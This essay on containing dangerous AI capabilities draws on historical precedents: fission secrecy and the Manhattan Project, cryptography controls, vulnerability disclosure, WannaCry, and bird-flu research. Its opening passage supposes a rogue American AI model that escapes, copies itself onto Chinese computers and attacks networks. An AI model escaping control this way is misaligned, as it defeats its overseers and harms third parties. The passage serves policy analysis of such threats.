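But the nuclear comparison has an important weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Here a state would have to strike first, based on a guess about how far a rival's research had got, and a wrong guess might start a war over an ordinary training run. Guessing right would be difficult because much of that research is hard to see from outside, and a small change in method could matter more than a new building.

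Sabotage could also make the race more tense. Thiergart expects the incentive to attack to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the AI research, because a developer that lost even a few weeks might never catch up. A government that believed this would hide and harden its projects, as the SL5 standard is meant to allow. That would make the weights harder to steal, but it would weaken the threat of sabotage that the strategy depends on and leave rivals knowing less about the projects.

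Direct communication would reduce some of these risks. Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a back channel to China, set up before a crisis, for discussing a rogue AI. The United States announced something similar on 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the plans include a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

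The channel could be valuable if an American model escaped. Washington could tell Beijing that the attacks on Chinese networks were not deliberate, and the two governments could compare what they were seeing. Washington could also explain why a large American data centre had suddenly gone offline.

Military hacking would help less if the United States wanted to delete copies of the model running on Chinese computers. China would have to decide very quickly whether to believe that the American hackers were targeting only the model. The United States could instead ask China to delete the copies, but it would have to reveal where they were, and China might keep one.

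## How did nuclear fission pass from scientists to the military?

Nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, is the closest precedent for scientists warning a government about a dangerous capability. Two chemists in Berlin discovered it in uranium in December 1938. Within months, a few physicists were trying to stop follow-up results from being published, and in October 1939 their warning reached President Roosevelt. The US Army took over the work on fission in 1942 and ran it until the start of 1947, when a civilian agency took charge.

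### The first attempt at secrecy

Fission releases energy, but a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons (uncharged particles) that split more nuclei. In January 1939 nobody had shown that splitting uranium released neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to find out and to keep the answer from Germany. He proposed that physicists in America, Britain and France discuss such results privately rather than publish them.

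Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, which he considered remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard believed that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

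In March, experiments at Columbia showed that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted that the majority was against him, and the Columbia teams asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the next events from letters, cables and interviews. Under Szilard's scheme, scientists would still send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. The editor of *Physical Review* and a laboratory in Washington joined, two prominent British physicists promised support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

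The scheme collapsed in Paris. Frédéric Joliot's team had already published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. On 31 March Szilard's allies cabled to ask the team to hold back further results. Joliot refused about a week later, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

Joliot had several reasons to refuse. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing both credit and funding for nuclear power research if someone else published first. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks, so the French assumed he had given up. The request also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, without Fermi's or Bohr's name on it. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that a US laboratory had already announced the same result.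 Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, attributes the refusal to a letter that reached *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the plan. In both versions, the French thought the Americans were not following their own plan.

Columbia then gave up too, partly because of a misunderstanding. When Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the experiments, he concluded that the secret was out. But the physicist had heard about them from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

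The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. In Germany, whose government Szilard feared most, it prompted scientists to write to the education ministry and the War Office, and official research began. Even so, secrecy would probably have gained only a little time, because fission was public and the possibility of an extremely destructive bomb was common knowledge, as *Nuclear Fission* (1986) points out.

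### Why the second attempt held

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In April 1940 Szilard asked a government committee to impose secrecy, but the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised this through the National Research Council that spring. Journal editors sent him any fission paper they had doubts about. He usually circulated it to a small subcommittee, then told the editor whether to print it. Scientists whose papers were withheld could expect to publish them eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

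Breit's system worked where Szilard's had failed, partly because it needed only a few American editors to agree, while Szilard's had needed rival laboratories in four countries. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard lacked. Papers kept their original dates, which protected authors' claims to their discoveries. Most importantly, France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Later, most physicists went into war work and had little to submit.

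The subcommittee included Lyman Briggs, who directed a federal agency and chaired the government's committee on uranium. Weart therefore goes slightly too far in describing the system as run entirely by physicists with no government participation.

One important paper was published just before the review system was running properly. On 15 June 1940, *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley scientists on turning uranium into a new element, neptunium. This was the first step towards making plutonium, which would later fuel the Nagasaki bomb. The two scientists had seen no connection with fission. Voluntary restraint had relied on authors to recognise dangerous results, but Breit's reviewers could also spot those that authors had missed. According to APS News (2024), the journal received the next two papers, which reported the discovery of plutonium, in January and March 1941. It printed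 them only after the war.

The most valuable secret may have been a measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and in spring 1940 Fermi found that carbon would do. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, the head of his department, persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It might also have made little difference, because the German government never formed a coherent strategy for its research.

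The lack of papers on fission was a clue that the research had become secret. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Physicists first approached the government in March 1939, when Fermi met Navy officials, who asked him to keep them informed. In July Szilard asked a Navy adviser for research money and learned that the Navy had almost no way to provide it.

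That summer Szilard began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He knew Albert Einstein was acquainted with the Queen of the Belgians, so he went to see him about warning Belgium. The plan changed after Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt. Sachs said it was useless to approach government departments and offered to deliver a letter to the President in person.

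Einstein signed the letter on 2 August 1939. In it, he warned that a chain reaction in uranium had become probable and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. He also suggested that Germany was already supporting such research and urged the United States to do the same, but he did not ask for controls on the research.

War in Europe delayed the meeting, and Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. The President was noncommittal that day but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. In *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt (1939) wrote that he had set up a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards (now NIST) and representatives of the Army and Navy. Briggs, the bureau's head, chaired this board, which was called the Uranium Committee.

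Szilard went to the first meeting, on 21 October, hoping only for an official endorsement that would help him raise private money. When the committee asked what he needed, he said that graphite for an experiment would cost about $2,000, and that further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. By his account, the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, then lectured the physicists that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, replied that in that case perhaps Congress could cut the Army's budget. Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

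The Army and Navy transferred $6,000 in February 1940. Szilard recalled that no one in the United States ran experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

He tried to speed things up by threatening to publish. In February 1940 he sent *Physical Review* a paper explaining how to build a reactor from graphite and uranium. He asked the editor not to print it yet, and the editor agreed to wait for his permission (Tate, 1940). Einstein then wrote a letter, which Sachs forwarded to the White House, warning that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up. The committee met again in April.

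In June Briggs called together a special advisory group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, who had raised the alarm, but he told them at the start that the group would dissolve after that meeting. According to Szilard's notes, the reason was that if the government spent heavily on uranium and the research failed, Congress might ask why it had taken advice from people who were not long-standing US citizens.

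### How long did serious action take?

The science was also uncertain. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and in May 1941 reviewers for the National Academy of Sciences did not expect one before 1945. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official history, this review and a second one disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who by then oversaw the government's wartime research. Bush wanted evidence that the work could produce results during the war.

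The evidence came in July 1941, when Bush saw a draft report by a British group called the MAUD Committee. The report estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would make an enormous explosion. It said that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the document was influential because it contained a specific plan from scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted. Even so, the effort nearly stalled, and when Marcus Oliphant, a member of the British group, visited in August, he found that Briggs had not shown the report to his own committee, according to Y-12's *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*.

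Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The President told him to move as quickly as possible, though he wanted to approve any production separately.

| Date | Step | Time since Einstein signed the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 1939 | Sachs briefs Roosevelt | 10 weeks |
| February 1940 | The Army and Navy provide $6,000 | 6 months |
| November 1940 | Columbia receives a $40,000 research contract | 15 months |
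| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt orders fast research | 26 months |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves Bush's plan, six weeks after Pearl Harbor | 29 months |
| 13 August 1942 | The Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | 3 years |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | Almost 3 years and 5 months |

October 1941 is a reasonable date for the start of serious action, two years after the warning reached the President and 31 months after the Navy first heard it. By November 1941 the government had approved only about $300,000 in total for uranium projects, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million.

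### What Army control achieved and missed

Bush handed construction to the Army Corps of Engineers in 1942 because it could build huge plants and keep them secret. General Leslie Groves took command in September. The scientists, who had led the work until then, now supported an engineering project that cost about $2.2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, which meant telling each worker only what the job required. The Nuclear Museum notes that nobody could travel between sites without his permission. Many employees learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Scientists resented compartmentalisation because it kept them from solving problems together. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where senior scientists could talk freely.

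The project achieved its main aim of building a bomb before the war ended. Secrecy helped by freeing Groves from ordinary political scrutiny, so he could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven methods. But a purchasing system designed to hide Los Alamos caused frustrating delays there. Secrecy also meant that even Harry Truman, who had been Vice President, did not receive his briefing on the project until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became President.

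The project failed to keep knowledge of the bomb from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence probably first learned of the bomb effort from British discussions of the MAUD report, before the US Army was involved. From summer 1942, Klaus Fuchs and other agents supplied information about the American project. Fuchs, a physicist who later worked at Los Alamos, needed to know much of what he stole to do his job. Compartmentalisation limits what a spy in an ordinary job can learn, but it protects much less against a trusted expert at the centre of a project. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise.

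The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Spying probably helped it do so sooner, but Bush and James Conant, his deputy in the project, had warned in September 1944 that the American lead would last no more than three or four years.

### How much say did the scientists have?

By the end of the war, Germany was hardly closer to a bomb than at the beginning, so the fear behind Einstein's letter had been mistaken. Einstein later said that he would not have "lifted a finger" had he known this, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. But the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, with Japan as its new target.

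On 31 May a group of senior officials and advisers called the Interim Committee discussed how to use the bomb. Over lunch they considered Lawrence's suggestion of a demonstration to persuade Japan to surrender. They rejected it, partly because the bomb might fail and partly because Japan might move American prisoners into the area. They favoured dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

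On 2 June, Arthur Compton, who oversaw the project's Chicago laboratory, told his staff about the discussions. A committee there that included Szilard and was led by the physicist James Franck quickly wrote a report. The Franck Report argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area would inevitably start an arms race that only international control of atomic power could stop.

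The Interim Committee asked its four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, whether a technical demonstration of the bomb would make Japan surrender. They concluded that it would not, and on 21 June the committee agreed. Szilard drafted petitions to the President in July, but on 25 July the Army Air Force received its order to attack.

Scientists were therefore present when officials made the decision, and those with the best access supported using the bomb. The Chicago group lacked comparable access and wrote its report after the committee had largely decided. Szilard had asked the government to develop a weapon, but he had no way to attach conditions to its use.

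### The return to civilian control

The scientists had more influence after the war, when Congress was openly debating who should control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945 would have given the military a strong presence on a new nine-member commission. Truman backed it at first, and Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it. Many scientists at Chicago and at the Oak Ridge uranium plants in Tennessee objected to military control of peacetime research. They particularly disliked the bill's penalties for security violations, which included ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Their lobbying slowed the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

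Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill in December. Groves opposed this one because it gave civilians custody of the weapons and, he thought, had weak security rules and too small a role for the military. Congress still passed it, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. By then the Army had kept control for a year after Hiroshima. It transferred control to the new Atomic Energy Commission on 1 January 1947.

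Five full-time civilians ran the commission. They had to consult a military liaison committee, which represented the armed forces, on military uses of atomic energy. The military could not overrule the commission by itself, but if the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, who could ask the President to settle it.

The Act did not bring back open science. Its "restricted data" category covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The commission could release information it judged safe, but everything else in the category was "born secret", even in private hands. The penalties were harsher than those in the May-Johnson bill, and someone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could be executed.

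### Does "born secret" work?

The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy stifled public debate about nuclear weapons. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, prepared to print his article, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop it. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in March.

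The injunction did not stop the information from spreading or other people from reaching similar conclusions. A researcher helping the defence found reports with similar details in the public part of the Los Alamos library, where officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the subject himself. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November, after the injunction had held it back for about six months.

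The rule worked better on a company that needed the government's cooperation. In the 1990s an Australian firm, Silex Systems, developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers. A cheap and compact method could help a country build a bomb in secret. In 2001 the US Energy Department classified parts of the technology as restricted data, even though it was privately developed abroad. American law could not easily bind a firm in Sydney, but the two governments had signed an agreement on the technology in 1999. Silex also wanted American partners and, eventually, a licensed plant. It accepted the controls and continued its work under them.

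Silex had good commercial reasons to keep its process secret anyway, while Morland wanted to publish. The rule has therefore worked best with people who had something to gain by following it.

AI is harder to contain than fission was. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and producing either one took huge plants that only a government would pay for. Officials could therefore control the materials even after the ideas had spread. Private companies build AI models with their own money, and a model's weights are easy to copy.

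## What do cryptography, software flaws and dangerous pathogens show?

Encryption methods and software flaws are only information, and so is much of what makes a laboratory virus dangerous. All three therefore resemble a model's weights more closely than uranium or plutonium does. The US government has tried to contain all three, but it has seldom kept knowledge secret for long once several independent groups had it. It has had more success restricting products, laboratories or grant money.

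### Cryptography: a letter from an NSA employee

Cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, was almost entirely a government field until the 1970s. The NSA both broke foreign codes and protected American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key and now protects most internet commerce. According to an internal NSA history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the two men had used no classified material, but the agency regarded their technique as classified anyway.

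In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium on the subject. He warned that the IEEE and its authors could face prosecution under arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

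Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics he should leave alone, but its staff would not tell him. AI developers face a similar problem today, because the benchmark for covered frontier models is classified.

Stanford's lawyer concluded that publishing was legal, though he could not rule out a prosecution. He told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students present their own papers, since Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman gave the talks on 10 October 1977 with the students standing beside him, and the government took no action. It was already late to keep public-key cryptography secret, because that summer *Scientific American* had described RSA, a public-key system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 7,000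 people wrote in for the technical report.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

The government had a firmer legal basis for acting against inventors who applied for patents. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein reports that the office gave no reason or end date for the order and did not explain how to appeal.

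Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order in April 1978 for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. The NSA's experts disagreed about the order, according to a declassified agency history that a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research directorate and the people who protected US communications opposed secrecy, and one official said so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman sided with it, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

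The inventors protested publicly and found allies in Congress. The government withdrew Davida's order in June, after about two months, and Nicolai's on 11 October, after about six. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA explained only that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived". A U.S. House of Representatives report later found that the invention secrecy system, created in wartime, was operating without scrutiny in peacetime.

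These orders could silence one inventor at a time, but they could do nothing about other people who already knew the same techniques, as the NSA's experts had told Inman.

### Voluntary review of papers

Inman first sought a law on cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, but the NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". The alternative came from a nine-member study group that the American Council on Education set up in 1980. It included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

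The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor journals would have to comply.

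Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two, and everyone was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. That is a good record, but cryptography was an unusually favourable field. Wallerstein points out that it had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject well. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, especially as more people entered the field.

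The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. It had relied on a small community sending papers to one expert agency, and by then that community had grown.

The NSA also tried to influence research before anyone wrote a paper. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, and in 1980 it offered to fund work by Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors. Adleman feared that his results would be classified. The foundation funded him instead, on condition that he report anything that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same terms for another RSA inventor, Ronald Rivest, and negotiated different ones. The NSA had approved one of Rivest's earlier applications, and he used the grant to develop RSA. According to the NSA's own history, the application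 was worded too generally for reviewers to see the threat.

### Why export controls lasted longer

The government was more successful at restricting cryptographic products than papers on cryptography. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, judge that export controls prevented the wide use of cryptography for about 40 years.

The export rules on encryption also weakened security inside the United States. A typical American computer firm made more than half its sales abroad, and it needed an individual licence naming the customer to export strong encryption. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive, and it would have shown foreign buyers that they were getting the weaker product. Many firms therefore built weak encryption into everything they sold.

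A 1992 deal made it easier to export encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so keys of that length were too weak for most business secrets.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the policy collapsed in the 1990s. The internet made encryption a commercial necessity, and firms in Europe and Asia were willing to supply it. Programmers around the world were also writing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and alter, so the government often had no single manufacturer to license. While a grand jury was investigating Philip Zimmermann over his email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book. The government did not challenge the book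 and later dropped the case against Zimmermann.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in February 1995. The State Department had told him that he needed an arms export licence to publish the code for his encryption program Snuffle, the instructions or even his academic paper about it. It later conceded that the paper was exempt, and a federal judge ruled in his favour.

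The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code can express ideas, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. Applications that went to the President had no deadline, and courts could not review the final decision. The rules also oddly exempted a printed program from licensing but not the same program on a floppy disk.

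This is weaker support for developers than it looks, because the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein lost in 2003, when the trial judge found that he no longer had standing to sue. The case helped end strict controls but did not settle whether they were constitutional.

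The damage was smaller than Inman had feared, because few people outside governments used strong encryption for many years. He has also changed his mind about the policy. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect private and government information, and cited the theft of design files for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm that weak security can do. Wallerstein had already noted in 1982 that too much secrecy could leave American businesses exposed. The June order against Anthropic similarly harmed defenders.

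### How researchers report software flaws

Most people who find a serious software flaw today don't ask a security agency whether they may publish. They follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which usually works like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software. If the company cannot be found or several companies share the flaw, a coordinator such as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help.
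2. The company confirms the flaw and writes a fix.
3. The two sides agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, and much less if attackers are already using the flaw.
4. The company releases the fix, and the finder publishes the details and gets the credit.

The deadline matters because a company might otherwise ignore the report. If it does nothing, the finder can publish the flaw anyway, which embarrasses the company but also exposes its customers to attack. The practice therefore depends on the threat of publication, which both sides would prefer to avoid.

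A software flaw only has to stay secret until a fix is ready, not for years. That is a much easier goal than the one the NSA set itself in cryptography. The program also has an obvious owner who can fix the flaw, whereas nobody could "fix" public-key cryptography.

### When the government finds the flaw

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can also keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The US government decides between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A secret version existed for years, and the government released a censored copy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued. The White House published a fuller charter in November 2017.

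Under that charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the government discloses a flaw by default unless it has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. A board of agencies considers each case. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017). Gizmodo's *White House Reveals How and When the US Keeps Security* reports that they have five days to deliberate, or less if attacks are under way. They ask how likely others are to exploit the flaw and what access it would give them. If they choose disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days when possible.

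Putting civilian agencies on the board gives a say to people who would have to deal with an attack. But the NSA runs the board's secretariat and has an interest in keeping useful flaws secret. The process is also easy to change. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) called it "policy not law", which any administration could rewrite "with the stroke of a pen". Senators introduced a bill in May 2017 to put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

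The charter requires an annual public report, but the first public figures appeared only in early 2025. They showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether disclosure is the default in practice.

The process would presumably cover flaws that officials find with an AI model such as Mythos, because the charter applies to newly discovered flaws that the government learns about. It would not cover the model's general ability to find flaws. If a developer reported such an ability to the NSA, the board would have no obvious role in deciding whether the agency should help contain the model or use it.

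### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA's handling of EternalBlue shows what can happen when an agency keeps a weapon. The tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers across a network. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and valued the intelligence it produced.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA hacking tools and began leaking them in August 2016. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

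WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts, according to the UK's National Audit Office. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, greatly slowed its spread by registering a web address he had found in its code, which turned out to work as an off switch.

The NSA kept the tool secret for years and was its only known holder, but once someone took a copy, every unpatched computer was at risk. It is not publicly known whether the agency put the flaw through the equities process, or whether officials would have decided differently if it had. They would have had to weigh real intelligence against a possible future attack.

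An earlier warning would have helped, but might not have prevented the attack. Microsoft's fix had been available for almost two months, but many organisations had not installed it. Some patched systems were still running alongside old machines that had no fix. How much a head start helps depends on what defenders do with it, and this also applies to the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

The Shadow Brokers leak changed policy more than years of secretly using software flaws had. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links the White House's new charter to demands for openness after the leak. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* links it to allegations that major attacks had used flaws the government withheld.

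### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 two teams with US government funding altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which react to flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic threat in nature and which mutations to watch for.

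The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, but *Science* and *Nature* delayed publication. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments and later extended it to about a year.

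On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The researchers had clarified their results, including that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Board members had also heard more about how the research could help track the virus in the wild. And officials had found no practical way to share the missing details only with the scientists and health agencies that needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

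This case also involved export rules. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one.

The board's advice delayed publication by about six months, which gave time for a better-informed decision. The warning came too late to do more because both teams had finished their experiments, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscripts. The best time to ask whether the work was worth the risk would have been before anyone funded it.

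### From censoring papers to pausing grants

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier to spread. It asked scientists to pause existing work voluntarily. The decision followed accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

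The pause lasted just over three years. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a policy that requires experts to review certain proposals before the department funds them. A project has to be scientifically sound, its benefits have to justify its risks, and there must be no safer, equally effective way to answer the same question. The department sent only a few projects through this review. That could mean few were dangerous enough to need it, or that officials had defined too narrowly which projects qualified. Outsiders struggled to tell which because the reviews were largely secret.

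A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace that policy within 120 days. The order cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States, at least until the new policy was complete. The White House science office missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy, so the suspension continued past the roughly four months it was supposed to last.

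Grant conditions are easier to enforce than requests to censor papers. A university that defies them can lose its money, and research on live viruses needs samples, trained staff and a secure laboratory. But a company that pays for its own experiments can mostly ignore grant conditions. The 2025 order directed officials to produce a strategy for privately funded research, which implies that the existing rules did not cover it. Private investors also fund most advanced AI development, so grant conditions would not cover that either.

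### What happened to anthrax in military hands

Military laboratories have guarded dangerous pathogens for decades, so their record is some evidence of how the armed forces might guard a dangerous model. That record includes two serious failures with anthrax.

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there who looked after the flask, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

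In 2011, a National Academies committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins' late hours in the laboratory, but no court tested its case. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an expert whom the Army had trusted with the material, as the Manhattan Project had trusted Klaus Fuchs.

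The second failure was an accident. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which was supposed to have killed the spores with radiation. The Pentagon's review that July found that Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over more than a decade, and the count later rose to nearly 200. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Dugway's staff had tested samples after irradiation, but the tests were not good enough to detect the few spores that survived.

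The two cases show that guards and clearances don't stop a trusted insider, and that an institution can wrongly believe for years that it has made something safe. They don't show that civilians do better, since the CDC, a civilian agency, had its own anthrax accident in 2014. Outside checks helped in the Dugway case, where a customer found the problem. They helped again in 2019, when the CDC ordered the Fort Detrick laboratory to stop work on the most dangerous pathogens because of problems including its treatment of waste water. The Army complied with the civilian agency's order.

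### What made containment hold?

| Case | Who raised the alarm? | Who responded? | Restriction | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers and patents | The NSA and one of its employees | The NSA and the Patent Office | Secrecy orders, then voluntary review | The orders lasted two to six months and the review about a decade, but the knowledge spread anyway |
| Cryptographic products | The NSA | The State Department, later the Commerce Department | Export licences | For about 40 years, until the internet and open-source software undermined them |
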